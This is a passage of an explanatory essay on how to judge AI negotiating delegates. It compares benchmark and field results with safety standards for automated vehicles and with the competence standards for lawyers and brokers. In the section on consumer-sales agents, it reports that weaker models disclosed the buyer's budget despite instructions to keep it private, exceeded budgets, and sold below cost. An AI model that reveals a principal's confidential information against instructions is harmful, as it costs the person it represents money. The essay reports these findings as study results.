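The captured share here counts a missed deal as zero. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, lost to all three rules, mainly because it missed almost half of the deals it could have closed. The other twelve models beat the best rule comfortably. (GPT-5.4 is another model that Microsoft found near zero in its marketplace.) Doubao and Opus 4.6 closed almost the same proportion of deals, yet the gap between their captured shares would be worth about $340 on the car.

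Because the researchers know exactly how the program behaves, they can calculate the best strategy against it. Opus 4.6 earned 76.3% of what that strategy would have, and GPT-5.4 earned 59.4%. Judging by these figures, the best strategy takes roughly 90% of the range, so even ideal play leaves this opponent something. Zhang and colleagues note that a strategy tuned to one program isn't a model of ideal bargaining in general.

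The researchers also gave some models extra information to find the causes of the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered only 1% of its gap when told the exact odds of each secret trait the seller program might have, but all of it when told the actual traits. It could bargain well once it knew the traits but handled uncertainty badly, even when it knew the odds. GPT-4o-mini still had 98% of its much larger gap after being told the actual traits. A provider can't give its delegate the seller's secrets, so the missing information excuses part of Opus 4.7's shortfall but almost none of GPT-4o-mini's.

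The models' poor use of helpful information looks easier to fix. All thirteen captured 0.009 to 0.063 less value for their principals when the program's messages gave honest hints about its stance than when they gave none. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their play brittle.

In a commercial version of the test, with resale values and running costs, Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the profit available across 192 scenarios. The best simple rule missed 50%. GPT-4o-mini missed 80%, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money.

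### Worse than no deal

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied such losses in consumer sales with an AI agent on each side. They used real electronics, vehicles and homes, with retail prices from public sources and wholesale costs estimated by GPT-4o. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, it should have refused to buy.

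Weak agents sometimes accepted deals they should have refused. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over the buyer's budget 11.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 6.3% of the time. As sellers, Qwen2.5-7B accepted less than the wholesale cost in 7.9% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 5.8%. The stronger models were more reliable, but GPT-4.1 still went over budget 2.2% of the time.

When the budget was generous, several of the weaker models paid more than the retail price, which both sides knew from the start. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then named a price near the budget and the agent accepted. Nearly anyone who knew the retail price would have done better alone, so a delegate that does this fails the better-than-unaided-human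 standard for almost every principal.

Agents with the largest budget also got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than agents with the smallest. Some of that gap is automatic, since a buyer with very little to spend can only buy at a deep discount. But the researchers also saw agents accept a price simply because it was under budget, though they had been told to get the lowest price possible.

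The losses from facing a stronger agent were less dramatic. Against the same strong seller, buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more than a buyer with a strong one. Sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less against the same strong buyer, and their profits fell by a larger percentage because they still had to cover the wholesale cost. The average sale in this comparison was $1.4 million, so homes largely determined the results, and a person buying a phone shouldn't expect the same percentages.

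These models are old, and the newer ones in TERMS-Bench rarely or never agreed to a price when no acceptable deal existed. AI delegates may well be improving faster at avoiding outright losses than at getting good prices.

### Who noticed the weaker model

Anthropic's Project Deal used real goods and real money. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. Four markets then ran in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent, and the employees carried out the deals from one of these two. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

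Opus's advantage of about $2.50 an item is 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. The advantage is itself an average, so this comparison is fairer than one with the $12 median price, which makes it look larger. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that the estimated price gaps could be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals, since the estimates cover only completed sales.

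Employees could do little about this by telling their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and Anthropic found no significant effect after accounting for that. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. If this holds elsewhere, a provider can't reasonably blame a poor price on customers' failure to ask for a tougher delegate.

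The best-known finding is that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the price gap. Both models' fairness ratings averaged close to the midpoint of the scale, which could mean either that the deals were fair or that ratings of deals unfair in opposite directions cancelled out.

The rankings are more informative. Twenty-eight employees had Haiku as their delegate in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. Seventeen ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. That is compatible with people choosing at random, but with so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have ruled out chance at the usual significance level, so some may well have noticed the difference. But they saw the results side by side. An ordinary customer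 sees only her own delegate's results and would find it harder to tell, which matters for whether competition can weed out weak delegates.

One man's agent, which ran on the stronger model, bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic concedes that a human probably wouldn't have made that purchase, so it probably failed the better-than-unaided-human standard, though it could look like a success if judged by price alone.

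### What people would have got alone

SocialReasoning-Bench measures how much value AI delegates leave unclaimed, but it doesn't show which of them do better than an unaided human, because, like Project Deal, it included nobody who bargained unaided.

A delegate that captures almost nothing can pass the better-than-unaided-human standard only if its principal would also have given away almost everything or failed to get a deal. In *PieArena*, by Zhu and colleagues, business students who sold property to GPT-5 kept 39.7% of the range. If ordinary buyers keep even a fraction of that, the delegates with results near zero in Microsoft's marketplace would fail this standard, and no stricter one would be needed to reject them. This is only a guess, because the students had training and faced a different opponent. GPT-4.1's two marketplace scores are another reason to give little weight to a comparison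 between different tests.

In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues also compared pairs of students directly with pairs of AI models, this time on the total value each pair created together in a job negotiation where both sides can gain from trading concessions. The 23 pairs of students scored 0.874 on average. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800, two copies of GPT-4.1 scored 0.805 and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.754, all significantly worse. GPT-5 did better than the students, at 0.960.

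The researchers then added software that made each model keep track of what both sides wanted and plan every round. Opus's score rose to 0.903, GPT-4.1's to 0.895 and Gemini's to 0.860, and no model was still significantly worse than the students. So providers could have avoided this shortfall without a better model. But the scores don't measure how each pair divided the value. A model that falls short of trained students may also still beat the average customer.

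*Choose Your Agent*, the study of the chip-trading game, comes closest to having an unaided group. Its 243 players could hand any turn to a delegate that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues compared these players' results with those of the 72 unaided players in the earlier study, which had the same pay and interface.

Groups with access to the delegate gained 0.084 more than the earlier, unaided groups. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the testing of three kinds of AI help (p = 0.10). Players used the delegate for only 49% of their offers and 26% of their replies, so the study can't show what full delegation would have achieved.

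Players who let the delegate make at least one offer had an average individual score of 0.201, compared with 0.179 for people in the earlier study, so they appear to have done better than they would have alone. But players in the same games who made all their own offers did better still, scoring 0.218. None of these differences is statistically reliable, and players chose whether to delegate, so the more skilful ones may have kept control.

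Another explanation, from Zhu and colleagues, is that the delegates proposed larger trades that benefited both sides, so people who didn't delegate gained from receiving these offers. If so, what a person can get alone depends on how many others delegate. In the chip game, that amount would rise as more people delegate. In a negotiation over the price of a car, it could fall, because a buyer who bargains alone would get less from a seller with a better delegate. Her own delegate would then meet the better-than-unaided-human standard more easily.

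## The "safer than a human driver" standard for automated vehicles

Regulators and carmakers have argued for about a decade over whether a self-driving car is good enough once it drives more safely than the people it replaces, a test much like the better-than-unaided-human standard. Unlike AI delegates, self-driving cars also have a long record of real results to compare with a human baseline.

### The case for a low bar

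In 2017 an ethics commission at Germany's transport ministry proposed that automated driving should have a *positive risk balance*, meaning that it must cause less harm overall than human driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes two of the commission's rules. The first allows authorities to license automated systems only if the systems are expected to meet this standard. The second accepts remaining risks that no technology could avoid, as long as the balance is positive.

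These rules require more than good average safety. A carmaker couldn't use them to defend a danger it could easily have removed, because they allow only unavoidable risks. Yet the German car industry used positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety, and the industry in general tends to argue that an expected fall in road deaths justifies putting the cars on the road.

The best-known argument for releasing cars that are only slightly safer comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, in their report *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of their scenarios for the United States:

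| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years until they cover 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The model adds up the lives saved in each year, which depend on three quantities:

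lives saved = deaths if humans did all the driving × automated share of miles × safety margin

If human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, automated cars that are 10% safer and cover a tenth of all miles would save 400 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover half of all miles would save 18,000. Releasing the cars early saves more lives because they are already common by the time they become very safe. If release is delayed until they are very safe, they still take decades to replace ordinary cars.

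RAND's model has eight variables, including changes in how much people drive and in the safety of ordinary cars. A much simpler version shows that the result depends mainly on the automated share and the safety margin. It holds deaths at 40,000 a year and lets the share and the margin grow steadily to the levels in the table. Early release then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and late release about 430,000. Both totals are lower than in RAND's scenario, which lets travel and deaths grow, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

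In this simple version, the initial 10% safety advantage hardly matters. Cars that were no safer than people in 2020, but still became 90% safer by 2035, would save only about 3,000 fewer lives. But if the cars stayed only 10% safer forever, early release would save 96,000 lives, less than a quarter of what waiting would save. The case for a low standard for release therefore depends on the cars improving a great deal afterward.

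Kalra and Groves expect automated vehicles to improve because the software learns from experience on the road, and a large fleet gathers experience faster than a few test cars. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios they ran. This suggests the result doesn't depend much on their other assumptions, but the cars presumably got much better in every scenario.

Kalra herself stops short of recommending release at 10%. A crash by even a fairly safe automated car could cause a backlash that halts the whole industry, so she thinks the right point is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, as RAND discloses, adding that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.)

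It is also hard to tell whether a car is 10% safer. Americans drive about 74 million miles for every road death. A fleet that caused 10% fewer deaths would have to drive about 25 billion miles before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. In 2023, robotaxi companies claimed between one and three million miles each. Minor crashes are far more common, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. But that rate is an uncertain guide to deaths, partly because one faulty software update could cause a cluster of serious crashes across a fleet.

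### What a good average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, say that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient.

One of their concerns is the choice of human baseline. A company could compare a new car in good weather on quiet city streets with the average American driver, who has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow, at dusk or drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A car driven only on the safest type could therefore look about five times safer than people driving on the most dangerous. The better-than-unaided-human standard for AI delegates has a similar weakness, since a delegate looks better the worse its principals are at haggling.

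A fair baseline does not settle who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen use the term *risk transfer* for a change that lowers total harm but raises it for some group. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that saved 1,000 occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians.

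A delegate can transfer losses in the same way. Suppose it buys the car with the $10,000 limit for $9,600 for each of 100 buyers. Ninety of them would have paid $9,700 on their own, so they gain $100 each. The other ten are good hagglers who would have paid $9,000, so they lose $600 each. The average buyer gains $30, so the delegate passes the standard on average. Unlike pedestrians, who can't opt out of other people's cars, the ten who lose money can stop using the delegate if they find out.

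Another fleet in their paper cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The company could prevent those deaths by making its cars stop. In Microsoft's terms for delegates, this fleet is "lucky" because it gets good results despite a careless process.

These examples are deliberately extreme, and Koopman and Widen concede that they are probably too specific to occur. Much of their argument also rests on predictions about what the public will tolerate, which is a separate question from what is right. A defender of the low bar could reply that banning the stop-sign fleet would bring back the other 90% of the deaths. That is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't excuse the company for leaving the fault in place.

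### Risk subsidy

Automated cars can also have a good average safety record even if the computer drives worse than a person. Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision is imminent, is common on new cars and rarer on old ones. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the ordinary fleet, where the braking accounts for the whole improvement. The same cars would be safer with a human driving. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy* because the braking offsets the harm from the computer's mistakes.

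Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and automatic emergency braking would reduce this to 80. Automated cars with the same braking system have 90 crashes over that distance. They crash 10% less often than the ordinary cars because the braking system prevents 20 crashes while the computer driver adds ten. They crash 12.5% more often than human drivers would with the same braking system.

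Something like this may already have happened with driver-assistance software that a person has to supervise. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which Goodall estimated that early users of one such feature had an 11% higher crash rate with it on than off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the average American car, which lacked comparable safety equipment.

Good price data can hide a delegate's poor haggling in the same way. Say the buyer would pay $9,700 alone, but only $9,400 if she had a list of what similar cars had sold for. A delegate that has the list and pays $9,600 does better than she would alone, but worse than she would with the same list.

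| | Without the extra tool | With the extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 crashes | 80 crashes |
| Computer driver | | 90 crashes |
| Buyer alone | $9,700 | $9,400 |
| Delegate | | $9,600 |

The list is worth $300 to her, but the delegate's haggling loses $200 of that, so the delegate appears to save her $100. Its provider could have served her better by sending her the list and letting her negotiate.

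Whether this delegate meets the floor depends on what counts as her unaided result. If she could easily have found the list and would have used it, she would have paid $9,400 alone, and the delegate fails. If she would never have looked, she is $100 better off, just as someone who moves from an old car into the automated one is safer. The risk subsidy shows that a better package was available and that a provider who credits the improvement to its negotiating software is misleading her, but not that the package is harmful.

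A tester can find such a subsidy by giving the human the same tools as the machine. For cars, the baseline would be people driving vehicles with the same safety features. For delegates, it would be people who haggle for themselves with the same price data. This comparison group costs little to add to any experiment that already includes unaided people.

### Judging one manoeuvre at a time

Koopman and Widen also want a test that doesn't depend on averages. If a computer driver causes harm by driving in a way that would be negligent in a human, they think the manufacturer should be responsible. Driving is negligent when it shows less care than an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in that situation.

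Their example is a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclining seat the manufacturer provided for naps. A human driver who ran the light would normally be negligent, and courts wouldn't excuse him because he had driven perfectly for 40 years. In the same way, a company whose cars have halved road deaths would still have to answer for running the red light.

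Under this test, a company can therefore be allowed to run its cars and still be blamed for the harm they cause, as the objection to the floor requires. This need not lead to more deaths, since a company that pays damages can keep its cars on the road.

The test can miss an increase in crashes. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake for no visible reason and get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers. The driver behind is at fault every time, so no robotaxi is ever negligent. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to show that their cars have fewer crashes in total as well as fewer at-fault crashes. They also expect computer drivers to drive defensively by allowing for other people's predictable mistakes.

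Microsoft's benchmark found the equivalent among delegates, some of which haggled sensibly but still paid close to the buyer's limit. These delegates would pass a test that looked only at process, while delegates that haggled badly but got a good price by luck would pass one that looked only at results.

Safety regulators already work more like this than the debate about averages suggests. American regulators look for "unreasonable risk", and British ones usually want risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Koopman and Widen, both in practice ask whether a company could or should have reduced a particular danger further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that didn't come to a full stop at stop signs. The same question applies to Delegate A's missing round of haggling.

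Their full list of criteria also includes following the industry's own safety standards and avoiding a "moral crumple zone", where a company shields its technology by blaming the nearest human. They have in mind the test driver in a fatal 2018 Uber crash. The driver received a criminal sentence, while Uber faced no charges even though investigators found deep flaws in its safety culture. A delegate's provider could similarly blame a bad price on the buyer's instructions.

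### Two tests in British law

Britain has written both an average and a standard of competence into law. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document from June, explains how it got there. In a joint report in 2022, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three standards for an automated vehicle:

1. It is as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
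2. It is as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault.
3. It is safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers and recommended that the law require them to publish a standard.

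The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

Meeting one aim does not guarantee meeting the other. Suppose that over some distance average drivers have 100 crashes and careful, competent drivers have 60. Automated vehicles with 80 crashes would make the roads safer if they replaced average drivers, but they would still crash more than careful, competent drivers. Automated vehicles with 60 would match those drivers, but if their convenience led people to travel twice as far, there would be 120 crashes instead of 100. The government expects that vehicles which drive carefully and competently will also make the roads safer overall. That seems likely, but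 the Act requires ministers to check every year whether both aims are being met.

The draft principles of June 2026 set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. Ten principles describe what such driving involves, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and responding properly to the emergency services. Officials can test these behaviours before a vehicle goes on sale, whereas crash statistics are available only afterwards. The government rejected a numerical target partly for that reason, and partly because the first British fleets will be too small to give reliable figures.

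Some of the principles address the problems that Koopman and Widen raise. The sixth rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Under the tenth, comparisons with human drivers should involve sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances. The principle doesn't mention the safety equipment in those drivers' cars, so whether it would account for a risk subsidy depends on how officials interpret "circumstances".

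When the government asked for views in 2025, some respondents complained that the standard was too low. They thought careful and competent driving was not a high standard even for people, and was unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. The government replied that careful and competent drivers are already better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It said nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure, and the behaviours respondents suggested for one were mostly the same as those for the lower one. It also said a higher standard would delay the vehicles and the improvement in road safety they would bring.

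The last point is RAND's argument applied to a stricter starting point, but without any estimate of the delay. Its strength depends on how many vehicles would pass the lower standard and fail the higher one. If the best vehicles are already much safer than a careful driver, a higher standard would mostly delay their weaker competitors, which would cause fewer deaths. The difficulty of defining a higher standard seems the better reason not to set one. Even the chosen standard needs interpretation, as members of the public in government-commissioned workshops found the phrase ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise version for automated lane-keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

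A draft international regulation gave the government another reason not to set a higher standard. The draft, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, too requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would also need a safety management system, credible test methods and a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the UK government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if adopted.

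### Waymo's average and California's freeways

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has by far the longest record. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas with no human driver. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The totals below follow from its published differences and percentages:

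| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault, as Koopman and Widen recommend. They give little support to the worry about cars getting hit from behind, since rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%, though most other kinds fell more. Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists fell by more than 80%, so there is no sign that Waymo is transferring risk to any of these groups.

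A risk subsidy could explain part of the improvement, because the human baseline includes old cars, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Safety equipment alone would have to prevent about four in five injury crashes, far more than the 20% in the example above. Waymo mentions separate research with the insurer Swiss Re that provides the right kind of check by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the latest vehicles.

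The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS read crash reports to pick out the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

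This is good independent evidence, although the mileage figures came from Waymo. No other company shares its mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out, and a crash involving an empty car can injure fewer people. The cars did not use freeways during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there.

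That gap mattered in November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Three had driven into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. There were no collisions or injuries.

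Similar incidents in the spring had already led Waymo to suspend its freeway rides and recall nearly 3,900 cars. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company gradually resumed the rides from late July. After the order in November, it again suspended them nationwide.

The order doesn't contradict Waymo's good average, because Waymo's human baseline leaves out freeways. The order is relevant here because the department based it on a specific dangerous behaviour that a competent driver would avoid, without asking whether Waymo's cars crash less on freeways than people do. The department noted that an earlier attempt to fix the behaviour had failed, and it acted before anyone was injured. The people most at risk were construction workers, who get no benefit from the rides.

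The department also let Waymo's taxis keep operating on ordinary streets, where the evidence for their safety is strong, and they can return to freeways once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. If they are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban may still cause some crashes, because passengers will go by ordinary car instead. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it does.

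Waymo judges its cars by more than a comparison with the average human driver. It says the crash figures are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough, a judgment it makes separately before each release. Some of its research compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired human driver, which is closer to the British standard of competence than to the average.

### From roads to bargains

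A test of whether an AI delegate does better than its principal would also benefit from a fair human baseline, an account of who loses, equal tools for the human and the machine, and a separate check for careless behaviour. Three differences between driving and bargaining affect how strict the test should be.

A crash often injures people who never agreed to ride in an automated car, whereas a poor bargain mostly harms the principal who chose the delegate. This weakens the case for banning mediocre delegates. A buyer who knows that a delegate settles early may still prefer it because it saves her an afternoon.

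Crashes leave damage, police reports and insurance claims, so even a careless company's record eventually becomes visible. When a delegate pays $9,600 for a car it could have bought for $9,300, the buyer still gets her car and nobody files a report. California could act on four cars because people saw them where they shouldn't have been, but a delegate could skip a round of haggling 100,000 times without anyone noticing. This makes a delegate's average performance harder to measure and gives testers more reason to examine how it negotiates.

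Driving and bargaining also differ in what a perfect result would be. Fewer crashes benefit everyone on the road, and the German commission's long-term aim was to prevent harm completely. A lower price only moves money from the seller to the buyer.

RAND's argument therefore doesn't transfer easily to delegates. It adds up lives saved over 50 years, and each one is a gain for society. Adding up the money that delegates save buyers would be misleading, because sellers lose the same amount. Releasing delegates early would benefit society through deals that would otherwise have failed, time saved, and terms that suit both sides better.

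The same problem affects the second aim of the British Act, safer roads than there would otherwise be. This aim has no counterpart when a delegate is negotiating only a price, because the two sides have no shared outcome to improve. The first aim carries over better, because a delegate can be judged on whether it bargained as a careful and competent person would have, whoever ends up with the money.

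But it is harder to establish what a careful and competent negotiator would have done. A court can judge a car that ran a red light against traffic law, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of good driving, but no law sets how many rounds to haggle over a used car. A careful-and-competent standard for delegates would have to draw on what people already expect of human agents who negotiate for others.

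## What human professionals owe beyond minimum competence

Lawyers, brokers and estate agents who negotiate for other people have to meet a *competence standard*, which requires them to perform as a competent practitioner would. The law hardly ever judges them by what the client could have done alone. Many of them also owe each client duties beyond competence.

### Setting a pass mark

The competence standard for lawyers starts with a licensing examination. NCME's *Standard Setting* (2025), a teaching module from an American council on educational measurement, defines the passing score as the lowest score at which examiners will treat a candidate as competent. Licensing bodies usually set this score by asking experts what the job requires, because passing a fixed share of candidates each year, such as the top 60%, would let in people who are unfit to practise when the group is weak.

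Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) explains a common way of doing this. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of a *minimally competent candidate*, someone who only just has the knowledge and skill to practise. For each question, every judge then estimates what percentage of such candidates would answer correctly. The average of all the estimates becomes the pass mark. With two judges and three questions, it might go like this:

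| Question | First judge | Second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a contract binding (easy) | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| When a court will admit hearsay (medium) | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Which state's law governs a dispute (hard) | 40% | 50% | 45% |

The three averages add up to 195%, so a minimally competent candidate would get 1.95 of the three questions right on average, and the pass mark is 65%. If the questions were easier, the estimates and the pass mark would both be higher.

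American bar examiners used a version of this method in May 2025 for the new NextGen Uniform Bar Exam. Schwartz (2025), who runs the testing department at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, describes the three-day workshop, which brought together 84 practising lawyers, judges, law teachers and admissions officials from 40 jurisdictions. They agreed that a minimally qualified new lawyer knows the core legal concepts, spots the significant issues, can do basic research and writes at a functional level. Such a lawyer might still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgment.

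The panelists estimated percentages for the multiple-choice questions, discussed them and then estimated again. For the written questions, they read real candidates' answers and picked out those that seemed just good enough. On the last day they said which pass marks and failure rates they would consider reasonable, to guard against a mark that was far too strict or lenient. The Conference only recommends a range of scores, and each jurisdiction chooses its own mark, so the same answers could qualify someone in one state but not in another.

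The panel judged the new lawyer by what the job requires and never had to consider how well clients could represent themselves. A retired judge may know more law than the newly qualified lawyer she hires. Someone who fails the examination by one mark can't practise, even though he could do much better in court than most members of the public. British law similarly judges automated vehicles against a careful and competent driver.

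A licence shows that its holder is "at least minimally ready for practice", in the words of The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101*, but not how well they will do for a particular client. American estate agents need a licence too, but *Heterogeneous Real Estate Agents and the Housing Cycle* (Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2019) found large differences among them. In data on 10.4 million listings, homes listed by inexperienced agents were less likely to sell, especially during the housing bust.

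### Ordinary care for each client

The law adds duties each time a client hires someone. The main American summary of these duties is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which defines agency as a *fiduciary* relationship, one in which a person must put someone else's interests first. An agent is a person or firm that agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

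Section 8.08 of the Restatement requires agents to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. Agents who claim special skills must perform as people with those skills normally do. Maine's statute on powers of attorney, which covers relatives and friends as well as professionals, has almost the same wording. Competence alone does not satisfy either text, so a car broker who knows how to haggle but stops a round early to go to lunch fails the diligence requirement.

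Agents can't count on the leniency that courts often show company managers. Rhee (2025), in *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms*, finds that the duty of care is broadest in agency law and narrower for people who run firms.

When practitioners disagree about what counts as competent, English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without muscle relaxants. Some doctors always used relaxants, while others thought the drugs too risky. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital, and courts have since applied the same test to other professions.

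On its own, this test would let a whole profession excuse its bad habits. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis. A judge may reject the opinion if the experts have not sensibly weighed the risks and benefits, though the Lords expected this to be rare.

The *Bolitho* qualification matters most in a new trade with low standards. If every car broker accepted the seller's first reasonable counteroffer, *Bolam* alone might protect them all. Under *Bolitho*, a court could ask why they stopped there, and pointing to common practice would be a weak answer.

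When a professional has been negligent, the court generally compares what the client got with what she would have got from competent service:

loss = result of competent service − actual result

Suppose a human broker had bought the used car from earlier instead of delegate A. The buyer would have paid $9,700 alone, the broker paid $9,600, and a competent broker would have paid $9,300. Her loss is $300. The broker can't defend himself by saying he saved her $100, because her loss is measured from the price a competent broker would have paid.

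A broker's duty doesn't depend on how well the client would have done alone, even when taking that into account would help her. Suppose a client who haggles well would have paid $9,000 on her own, but she hires a competent broker who pays $9,300. Hiring him has cost her $300, but he did his job properly and owes her nothing. The competence standard is therefore not simply a stricter version of the better-than-unaided-human standard. Although it protects weak hagglers from careless brokers, a broker can meet it and still leave a strong haggler worse off than if she had bargained alone.

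### A fair settlement and an incompetent lawyer

Courts have applied this comparison to negotiations. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Ziegelheim v. Apollo* (1992), Miriam Ziegelheim sued the lawyer who had negotiated her divorce settlement. She received alimony and about $324,000 in property, while her husband received property worth about $2,088,000. She claimed that the lawyer had failed to find some of her husband's assets and had told her that wives could expect only 10% to 20% of the marital estate at trial. She said that a competent lawyer would not have been so pessimistic, and that with better advice she would have refused the deal.

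One client who sued her divorce lawyer had told the judge that the settlement was fair and that she had accepted it voluntarily. In Pennsylvania, that would normally have ended her claim, since the courts there had decided a year earlier that a client who agrees to a settlement can sue her lawyer only for fraud. The New Jersey court rejected that rule and let her pursue her case. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *Consent to Settlement Agreement May Not Bar Negligence Claim*, the court reasoned that a "fair and equitable" settlement doesn't prove that the lawyer was competent, or that a competent one wouldn't have obtained more.

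The court was deciding only whether she could sue, so it assumed her account was true. But its reasoning resembles the objection to the better-than-unaided-human standard, because the court treated an acceptable result and competent service as separate matters.

Winning such a case is much harder than being allowed to bring it, because the client has to show that the other side would have agreed to better terms. Hinshaw's *Plaintiffs Failed to Establish Causation and Damages* describes a California case about a $2.6 million settlement for land the government was taking. The trial judge found that a competent lawyer would have settled for about $3.2 million, partly because this lawyer usually obtained 70% of the appraised value, and awarded the clients the $574,000 difference. The appeals court reversed the award because clients must prove they would "certainly have received more money" in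 a settlement or at trial, and the lawyer's usual results didn't prove that.

English law makes this step easier. The London law firm Kingsley Napley explains that a client must show that the service fell below that of a reasonably competent solicitor or barrister and that this caused a loss. But when the loss depends on what someone else would have done, the client can recover for a lost chance. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a retailer sued solicitors who had failed to warn it that an acquisition would expose it to liabilities on old leases. The Court of Appeal held that the retailer had to prove it would have tried to renegotiate, but then needed to show only a real and substantial chance that the seller would have agreed.

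In the car example, suppose there was a 60% chance that the seller would have cut the price by another $300. An English court could award the buyer 60% of $300, or $180. A court that required certainty would award her nothing, even though her broker had been just as careless.

*Settlement Malpractice* (Moffitt, 2019) found 16,741 reported legal malpractice cases in eleven US states from 2008 to 2017. Only 125, or 0.75%, were about settlements, although most civil lawsuits settle. The lawyer won 84 of these cases and the client won nine. Most of the rest had no recorded outcome.

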